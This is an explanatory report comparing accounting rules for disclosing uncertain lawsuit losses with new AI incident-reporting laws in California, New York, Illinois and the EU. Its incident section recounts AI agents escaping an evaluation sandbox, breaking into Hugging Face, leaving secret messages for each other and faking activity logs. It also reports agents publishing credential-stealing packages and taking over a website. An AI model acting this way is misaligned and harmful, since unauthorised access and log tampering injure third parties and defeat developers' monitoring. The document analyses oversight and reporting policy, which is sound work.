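# What corporate disclosure of uncertain litigation losses teaches about AI risk reporting

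## How accounting rules treat a lawsuit that may be lost

A loss contingency is a possible loss, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit, that depends on future events. Since 1975, a US accounting standard has required companies to warn investors of such losses and to record them once they become probable. The standard is relevant to newer laws that make developers of artificial intelligence (AI) report incidents and harms, because both require a company to report bad news about itself before the outcome is known.

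The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes accounting standards for US companies, issued the rule in March 1975 as Statement No. 5 (SFAS 5). Since 2009 it has been part of FASB's codification as ASC 450. The wording has barely changed. *AU Section 337B*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, reprints parts of the 1975 text, and its definitions of the key terms match the current glossary word for word. In 1976, FASB added an interpretation on losses that a company can estimate only as a range. It also tried to require fuller disclosure but dropped that project in July 2012, according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*.

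### How likely is the loss?

The company must first classify the loss by how likely a future event, such as a verdict or settlement, is to confirm it. The loss is *probable* if the event is "likely to occur", *remote* if the chance is "slight", and *reasonably possible* if the chance is "more than remote but less than likely".

FASB attached no percentages to these words, so accountants have supplied their own. *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, from the accounting firm Deloitte, puts the floor for "probable" at 70 percent and reports that in practice "remote" means 10 percent or less. *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, also uses 10 percent for "remote" but describes "probable" only as "a high likelihood". Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, wrote in 2011 that for environmental liabilities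 people took "probable" to mean somewhat more than 50 percent. Banks at one time took it to mean "virtually certain", and FASB explained in a later standard on bad loans that it had not intended this meaning and that this reading was delaying the recognition of losses.

Deloitte puts the middle band at just above 10 percent to just under 70 percent. A company that estimates a one-in-eight chance of losing must therefore publish the same kind of note as one that estimates a two-in-three chance.

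### Recording a loss and disclosing one

When a company accrues a loss, it records the loss before paying any money, as a charge that lowers reported profit. The accrual does not set aside any cash, and ASC 450 forbids companies to call it a "reserve".

A company must accrue a loss from a lawsuit if the information it has before it issues its accounts shows that it had probably incurred a liability by the date of those accounts, and if it can reasonably estimate the amount.

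The liability has to come from something that has already happened. In litigation, as KPMG explains, that is the underlying incident, not the filing of the suit. Suppose a product injures a customer in December and the customer sues in February, before the company has published its December accounts. If the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, the charge belongs in December. But a company with a fleet of vehicles may not accrue for the accidents its drivers will cause next year, even if it can predict their cost quite well. Before 1975, many companies without insurance did roughly this. They charged a notional premium against profit every year and set actual losses from fires or explosions against the balance. SFAS 5 ended the practice. The rule therefore served partly to limit early charges, which helps explain why it works imperfectly as an early warning.

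The need for a reasonable estimate should rarely keep a probable loss out of a company's accounts, because a range is enough. KPMG finds it rare for a company to omit a probable loss because it cannot estimate the amount, and would not expect a company to keep giving that reason over several periods. The company accrues the best estimate in the range, or the lowest figure if none is a better estimate than the others.

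FASB gives the example of a company that has lost a trial and is waiting for the court to set damages, which it expects to be between $3 million and $9 million. If no amount in that range is a better estimate than any other, the company accrues $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. If $4 million is the best estimate, it accrues $4 million and discloses a possible further loss of $5 million. If the trial is still under way and the company judges a loss only reasonably possible, it accrues nothing and describes the suit and the possible loss in its notes. FASB chose the minimum for cases with no best estimate because the final loss is unlikely to be lower, so a reader who treats that minimum as a forecast will usually underestimate the loss.

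Companies must disclose more possible losses than they must accrue. Whenever a loss, or a loss beyond the amount accrued, is at least reasonably possible, the company must describe the nature of the contingency and either estimate the possible loss, as a figure or a range, or state that it cannot. Many companies have chosen the second option, saying they could not estimate with precision or confidence. According to KPMG, SEC staff have responded that neither "precision" nor "confidence" appears in the standard.

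A note can comply fully and still disclose little. In FASB's model disclosure, a competitor has sued a company for $200 million over a patent. The company has offered $5 million to settle, and the plaintiff has asked for $35 million. The company estimates its liability at $10 million to $35 million and accrues $10 million. In its note, it gives the date and subject of the suit, claims "meritorious defenses", and says the loss could exceed the accrual by up to $25 million. It discloses neither the $10 million accrual nor the $200 million claim.

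The rules are less strict about claims that nobody has made yet. If no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, the company must disclose it only if someone will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. The 1975 text gives the example of a company that suspects it has infringed a patent whose owner hasn't noticed. If the company judges that the owner will probably not bring a claim, it doesn't have to accrue a loss or disclose the matter. Accidents and government investigations are more likely to require disclosure under this test, because lawsuits predictably follow them.

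All of these duties apply only to material items, meaning those important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about them. SEC staff tie the test to the decision to buy or sell the company's securities. The size of the loss relative to the company's earnings matters a good deal. A $100 million suit could be serious for a company that earns $300 million a year, while one that earns $50 billion may be able to leave it out. According to a 2004 speech by Scott Taub, then deputy chief accountant in the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, a company deciding whether to disclose should test the largest loss that is reasonably possible. If a material further loss is reasonably possible, SEC staff guidance requires the company to estimate it or state that it cannot, so saying that it expects no material effect is not enough.

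### One lawsuit over five quarters

A hypothetical company faces a suit that would cost it between $50 million and $150 million if it lost, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than any other. If every figure is equally likely, losing would cost $100 million on average, so the expected loss is $100 million multiplied by the chance of losing. The company revises its estimate of that chance every quarter, keeps the estimate private, and interprets the probability bands as Deloitte does.

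| Quarter | Chance of losing | Band | Expected loss | Total accrued | Required in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Remote | $5 million | $0 | Nothing |
| 2 | 30% | Reasonably possible | $30 million | $0 | The suit, with the $50–150 million range or a statement that the company cannot estimate |
| 3 | 60% | Reasonably possible | $60 million | $0 | The same as in quarter 2 |
| 4 | 75% | Probable | $75 million | $50 million | The suit, and a possible further loss of up to $100 million |
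| 5 | Settled for $110 million | – | $110 million | $110 million | The settlement |

In the first quarter, the notes don't mention the suit. In the second, the company discloses it, with or without a range of possible losses, and profit is unaffected. In the third, the chance of losing doubles, raising the expected loss from $30 million to $60 million, but the likelihood bands don't require the company to change the note. KPMG does advise companies to revisit the note every period, and SEC staff expect the numbers to become firmer as a case nears its end. In the fourth quarter, the chance of losing rises by another 15 percentage points, a smaller increase than the one before, and the accrual goes from zero to $50 million. The settlement adds another $60 million a quarter later.

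The full $110 million reduces profit in two quarters. By the end of the third quarter, the expected loss is already more than half that amount.

A company's own conduct often triggers the requirement to record a loss. According to Deloitte, an offer to settle creates a presumption that the loss is probable, and the amount offered becomes the bottom of the range of estimated losses. Withdrawing the offer before the accounts come out generally does not change this. A company that has avoided making an offer may therefore record no loss until shortly before it pays. In the same 2004 speech, Taub said he found it "somewhat surprising" how often the recorded loss was zero until the company announced a large settlement.

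Losing a trial does not by itself force a company to accrue a loss, since it may win on appeal, but to avoid accruing, the company needs strong enough evidence that a loss is no longer "probable". An accrued liability can also drop suddenly. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company accrues a loss after a $10 million jury verdict, then removes the liability four years later when an appeals court throws out the verdict and the company no longer thinks a loss is probable.

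Once the company has accrued a loss, it does not go back and correct quarters 2 and 3. A new figure based on new facts is a change of estimate, which affects only the current and later periods. If the company had the facts earlier and ignored them, that is an error, and the company must restate the old accounts if the error is material. Outsiders find it hard to tell a change of estimate from an error because the company never publishes its estimates of 30, 60 and 75 percent.

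Under ASC 450, a company considers the probability of a loss when deciding whether to record it at all. KPMG argues that the company may not then use probability again to set the amount. In KPMG's example, a claim has a 90 percent chance of settling for $1 million and a 10 percent chance of settling for $50,000. The company records $1 million, although the expected value is $905,000. The standard also describes the alternative, fair value accounting, under which a liability is worth what a third party would charge to take it over. A third party would charge something even for a loss that will probably never happen.

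There is a decent argument for this, since the lawsuit in the table will cost either nothing or between $50 million and $150 million, and a $30 million charge in the second quarter would prove wrong whatever happened. But an investor pricing the company that quarter needs a number close to $30 million. The income statement shows zero, and the notes give, at best, a range without probabilities. Disclosure is supposed to close that gap, but it does so only if the company gives the range and the reader estimates the probabilities well, because ASC 450 does not require the company to publish them.

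### The international standard

Companies that report under international rules follow *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). IAS 37 also uses the word "probable", but defines it as more likely than not. In a lawsuit, a company records a "provision", the international term for this kind of accrual, once the evidence makes it more likely than not that it has an obligation and it can estimate the amount reliably. It records its best estimate, which is the mid-point when every point in a range is equally likely.

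Under IAS 37 the company in the table would record $100 million in the third quarter, when its US counterpart records nothing and the expected loss is $60 million. It might argue for less, since the IASB also describes the best estimate as what a company would rationally pay to be rid of the obligation. The provision jumps earlier and by more than under US rules, but it still jumps, since it would have been zero if the chance of losing were 49 percent. IAS 37 does use expected value for large groups of similar items, such as product warranties, where the odds average out. Suppose 75 percent of goods will have no defects, 20 percent will have minor ones and 5 percent will have major ones. If repairs would cost 1 million were every item sold to have a minor defect, and 4 million were every item to have a major one, the provision is 400,000.

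Under the international standard IAS 37, a company may say that it cannot estimate a provision only in "extremely rare" cases. As in the US, it must disclose an unrecorded loss unless the chance of paying is remote, and include an estimate "where practicable".

The standards also differ on prejudice, the harm to a company's defence when disclosure reveals to the other side what the company expects to pay. In extremely rare cases, IAS 37 lets a company withhold information that would "prejudice seriously" its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute, say that it has left something out, and explain why. ASC 450 has no such exemption. SEC staff have acknowledged the concern, and KPMG notes that a company can reduce it by reporting similar cases as one total, because ASC 450 does not require a figure for each. The British accountancy institute ICAEW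 lists three proposed amendments to IAS 37's criteria for recognising and measuring provisions, on which the IASB has been consulting.

### Where the warnings appear

Investors in a US listed company can find its ASC 450 disclosures in the notes to the financial statements, in both annual and quarterly reports. The company must repeat them in each report until the lawsuit ends or becomes immaterial.

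Item 103 of the SEC's Regulation S-K separately requires companies to disclose material pending lawsuits, other than routine litigation incidental to the business, regardless of which likelihood band the loss falls in. Companies must give the name of the court, the filing date, the main parties, the alleged facts and the relief sought. In the first quarter of the example, the company could therefore report the suit and the sum claimed under legal proceedings without mentioning it in the notes. SEC staff have observed that some companies write one long factual account for this item and paste it into the notes, where it gives investors little idea of the exposure.

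Management's discussion of results must also cover known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company's finances. Companies also list risk factors for investors, but these tend to be general, and a general warning about litigation does not satisfy ASC 450. Taub stated that vague references to litigation risk are not sufficient without information about the specific losses under evaluation.

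In each of these places, the company's managers make the first judgement. They decide whether a case is material, which band it falls into and whether they can estimate the loss. ASC 450 directs them to consider the progress of the case, their lawyers' views, their own and other companies' experience, and how they intend to respond, so a decision to fight or settle affects their assessment of the odds. Deloitte cautions that a lawyer's promise of a vigorous defence does not excuse managers from assessing the probability of loss, and that a lawyer's confidence in an appeal does not by itself justify leaving a loss out. Auditors review these judgements afterwards. Anyone can check the legal proceedings item against the court docket, which shows who sued, when and usually for what, but there is no public record against which to check the managers' assessment of the odds.

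## What AI developers must report, to whom and how fast

ASC 450 requires a company to warn investors about a loss it may suffer later. The new AI laws mostly require a developer to report harm that its model has already caused, and the report goes to a government office instead of the public. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The US has no federal equivalent.

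### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, has the full text under *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but some other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year.

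The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

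A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

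LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), which also covers SB 53, that three of these four categories require harm to have happened already. On that reading, a model could escape its developer's control and destroy $900 million of other companies' data without triggering any of the three, if nobody was hurt. Only the fourth category, deception by the model, can be reportable before any harm occurs. Lawmakers narrowed some categories during the bill's passage to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

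The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. If people are in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend the report but doesn't have to.

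Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential Cal OES portal. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the governor that anonymises and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53 also requires some reports that don't depend on an incident. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These confidential summaries are the closest the law comes to an early warning, since a developer could describe a growing danger in them before anything has gone wrong. But they cover only the assessments the developer chooses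 to carry out. As LawAI notes, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal use less thoroughly.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which probably includes every widely used model.

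The main difference is speed. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The starting point also differs. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

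Illinois enacted its law in the summer of 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the signed act and repeats California's four categories. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, gives a 72-hour deadline that runs only from reasonable belief. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes the Illinois law as otherwise quite similar to California's, with additions such as independent audits from 2028.

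These differences in wording could shift a deadline by weeks. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises an alarm on day 0. By day 4, engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on day 20 an internal investigation confirms it. In Illinois, the report is due on day 7. New York's act gives two starting points joined by "or" and doesn't say which one prevails. The report is due on day 7 if the earlier one governs, but a developer might argue for day 23. California's law doesn't define "discovering", so the report is due on day 19 if the word means having a reasonable belief, or on day 35 if it means having confirmed the incident.

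In New York, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), from a news site that follows AI incidents, reports that the office opened its online portal on 10 November. In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws and plan anonymised annual summaries. New York's first is planned for 2028, and Illinois's for no later than January 2029 under the engrossed bill.

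Neither New York's act nor the Illinois bill counts a fall in share value as property damage. An incident that cut a developer's market value by $2 billion would matter a great deal to the investors ASC 450 is meant to inform, but that loss would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for models and systems. A model is roughly a set of trained weights, and a system is a product that uses a model for some purpose.

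Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

The act doesn't define "without undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary. Providers can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI has signed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasts the Code's tiered deadlines with New York's single one. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,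 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The definition of "serious incident" fits AI models badly. Legislators wrote it for systems, before ChatGPT led them to add a chapter on general-purpose models, and then reused it unchanged. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

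- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch note in their LawAI article that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition of a serious incident would leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice does the same. Neither document binds companies or courts.

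Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but the report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

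The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish these incident reports, and it places the authorities that receive them under a duty of confidentiality. It does allow EU regulators to share information with their US counterparts.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
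| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same four | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; same for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Same threshold as California | Same four in the engrossed bill | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; same for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised annual summary by 2029 in the engrossed bill |
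| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers, usually above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU, high-risk systems | System providers | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |

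### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure, and that it did not know which model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI identified them as a combination that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, and said it had intentionally reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

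The rest came out in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post and promised more "in the coming weeks". In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them access. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators examined only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

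SB 53 required none of these disclosures, according to the state. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

For three of the four categories this is easy to follow, because there were no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception category is harder. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and by OpenAI's account this one measured hacking ability. The late-August investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity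 logs, which looks much like using deceptive techniques against a developer's monitoring. In that case, the incident was reportable if the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow had given his view about two weeks before the investigation came out.

The law also covers only models above the computing threshold, so it may not have applied to the incident. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach was above that threshold.

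If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had little time to report it. Even if it learned of its models' role only on 21 July, the day it disclosed the incident publicly, its report would have been due in California by 5 August. In New York and Illinois, the report would have been due by 24 July if their 72-hour laws had been in force.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research group, points out that OpenAI did notify the EU. Bastians and Herbosch think the incident was reportable there, but their argument relies on the Commission's non-binding view that a serious cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident, and on reading "breach" to include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. It also requires the involvement of a model on the EU market, since the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses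 only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol met this condition because OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Because Sol was involved, they argue, the report also had to cover the unreleased model, which could not have triggered the duty on its own.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no official report. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

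In September, the Commission was also looking into an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May. A spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from the company (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The following month, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, summarising reporting by Euronews). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

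### Has anyone filed a report in California?

No report of a critical safety incident under SB 53 is publicly known. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed.

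The silence is weak evidence either way, because the reports are confidential and several well-known incidents seem to have fallen outside the law. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The first annual summary from Cal OES may show whether anyone has filed a report, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders won't be able to check whether a particular company reported a particular event.

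An outsider can compare a company's legal proceedings item with the court docket, but AI incidents have no docket. The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because the victim noticed and disclosed it. GovAI's brief notes that other recent cases came to light through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. Apart from the developers' announcements, these are a kind of outside record, but nobody keeps them systematically.

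On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on them to disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to check it. Singer and colleagues think that early choices, including how officials sort through incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents. The second point looks well founded, because SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later policy, yet the officials who administer it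 say it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year. Executive order N-9-26, from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration, now calls for a new definition of "critical safety incident".

### Federal law and proposals

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 16 September 2026). Some general rules can still apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

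Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require reports much earlier than the state laws do. AI companies would have to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, even if it harmed no one. The bill's sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Congress had not passed it by mid-September 2026.

Senators were also considering a proposal based on a "duty of care", under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask for evidence of their precautions, but companies would have to provide it only when asked.

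The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would pre-empt some state law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the bill's provisions on frontier models, including incident reporting, closely follow the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also notes that the draft could still change. If Congress kept the state definitions, the same reporting threshold would apply nationwide, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall below it.

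### What the developer has to judge

Each of these rules leaves a decision to the company that would have to report. Under SB 53, the hardest decision is whether a model's deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which LawAI says a developer cannot judge with confidence. New York and Illinois kept that phrase, and developers there must also decide when the facts support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

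In the EU, a provider of a general-purpose model has to decide whether an incident, particularly a cybersecurity breach, is "serious". Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an event must be. Bastians and Herbosch suggest some signs of seriousness in the Hugging Face case, such as the number of agents and the fact that they got around isolation controls, though these criteria are their own. The provider of a high-risk system has to judge whether its system was reasonably likely to have caused the harm.

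"Probable" and "reasonably possible" are vague too, but they are points on a single scale, and a company that doubts a loss is probable usually still has to disclose it as reasonably possible. Under the "materially increased" standard, a developer must compare the risk of a catastrophe with a baseline that the law does not define, and if it decides the increase is just short of material, it does not have to report it.

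## How late and how incomplete lawsuit disclosures have been

Managers assess lawsuits in private, much as AI developers assess incidents. But lawsuits leave public records, which researchers have used to check what companies told investors.

The usual complaint that companies delay and understate combines three different failures. A company can leave a suit out of its reports altogether, mention the suit but give no early warning that the loss may be material before the case ends, or give that warning without a figure. There is good evidence that companies leave out figures, and fairly good evidence that about half of material losses arrive without an early warning. It is much less clear that companies often hide serious suits altogether, although the most striking statistic in this research seems to support that claim.

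### Suits that never appear in a company's reports

Fesler and Hagler (1989), in *Litigation Disclosures Under SFAS No. 5*, used actual cases to study how disclosure varied with company size, court level and how the case ended. Companies commonly failed to disclose suits, even when the sums were fairly large relative to the company. Fesler and Hagler attributed this to the room for judgement in SFAS 5 and to lawyers' duty to protect their clients. Desir, Fanning and Pfeiffer studied the subject again in 2010, while FASB was considering a tougher rule. According to Billings, Petrovits and Wang (2021), in *The scale and scope of corporate litigation exposure*, both studies found that companies do not always disclose a material suit in the period just before it ends.

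"Not always" could mean anything from rarely to nearly always. These early studies also generally picked their cases from company filings, so their samples left out suits that no company ever mentioned.

Billings and her co-authors avoided this problem by starting from court records. For the 2021 draft, they used PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, to download the names of plaintiffs and defendants in 450,009 lawsuits filed in the 94 federal district courts from 2006 to 2016. The suits fell into 14 categories, including employment discrimination, patents, antitrust and pollution. The researchers used software to match the defendants' names to a list of public companies and their subsidiaries, allowing for small differences in spelling, and removed false matches by hand. After dropping financial firms and cases with missing data, they had 90,255 pairs of a lawsuit and a public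 company defending it. They looked for each pair in Audit Analytics' *Litigation Database*, a commercial product that takes its cases from SEC filings, to see whether the company had disclosed the suit.

The published study, *Incidence, Risk, and Disclosure of Corporate Litigation* (Billings, Holthausen and colleagues, 2026), is larger. It covers 174,782 lawsuits against 218,437 defendants from 2006 to 2021, and now includes contract, corruption and securities claims. The team's 2024 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Insights on the Incidence, Disclosure, and Risk of Corporate Litigation*, uses a near-identical sample. It reports that, excluding securities cases, 2.7 percent of defendants disclosed the suit at any point during or after the case. The 2021 draft had put the rate at 3 percent. For shareholder class actions, the rate was above 90 percent.

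The 2.7 percent figure is a poor measure of how many serious suits companies hide, because it counts all suits, including minor ones. More than a third of the suits in the 2021 sample were civil rights claims, mostly over employment, and companies disclosed 0.2 percent of those, compared with 7.4 percent of intellectual property suits. A common rule of thumb among auditors treats a loss as material if it reaches 0.5 percent of assets. For the median company, which had about $2 billion in assets, that is about $10 million, and few individual discrimination claims cost that much. Billings and colleagues caution that the undisclosed losses may have been immaterial or remote.

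The method also misses suits that a company reports as a group. Johnson & Johnson reported in its 2020 annual report that roughly 25,000 plaintiffs blamed its talcum powder for cancer and other injuries, but did not list every suit. In a separate sample of 193,712 personal injury suits against public companies, the researchers could match only 77 to an individual disclosure.

However, the published article reports that 23 percent of defendants lost market value worth more than 10 percent of their current assets (cash and other assets a company expects to use up or turn into cash within a year) around the date of filing. SEC rules let companies leave out damages claims below 10 percent of current assets. A reader might conclude that nearly a quarter of the suits were serious and that companies hid most of them.

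But share prices move for many reasons. A company worth $5 billion with current assets of $1 billion would pass the threshold if its shares dipped by slightly more than 2 percent in an ordinary week, because it would lose over $100 million in value. In the 2021 sample, after allowing for general market movements, 22 percent of defendants saw their shares fall by more than 2 percent in the days after the filing, and 21 percent saw them rise by more than 2 percent. If the suits had been driving the prices, falls should have been much more common than rises. The gap was wider among suits that companies disclosed, with falls in 33 percent of cases and rises in 26 percent, so companies do seem to pick out some of the suits investors care about.

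Suits that companies lost are a better test, since a company can hardly say that a suit it lost had no chance. The 2021 draft has the fullest breakdown. The last three columns cover only the suits that companies disclosed.

| Outcome | Defendants | Disclosed the suit | Within 90 days of filing | Within a year | Before the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 2,533 | 7.2% | 45% | 71% | 85% |
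| Won | 7,712 | 3.1% | 62% | 82% | 85% |
| Settled | 33,355 | 3.0% | 59% | 86% | 90% |
| All, including transferred and dismissed | 90,255 | 3.0% | 60% | 85% | 87% |

Companies disclosed lost suits more than twice as often as suits they won, as one would expect if they had some idea of the odds. They still left out 93 percent of the suits they lost. Only 154 of the 2,533 losing defendants, or 6 percent, disclosed the suit before losing it. According to the 2024 summary, the disclosure rate for lost cases was highest in 2010, at 11.0 percent, and by 2020 it had dropped to 4.4 percent.

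This is harder to explain away, though not impossible. A company can lose and owe very little. The outcome data cover only the first-named defendant, so some companies listed as losing may have won or settled. The mix of suits also changed over those years, as claims that websites were inaccessible to disabled people rose sharply. Losing such a claim probably costs little, which may account for some of the fall.

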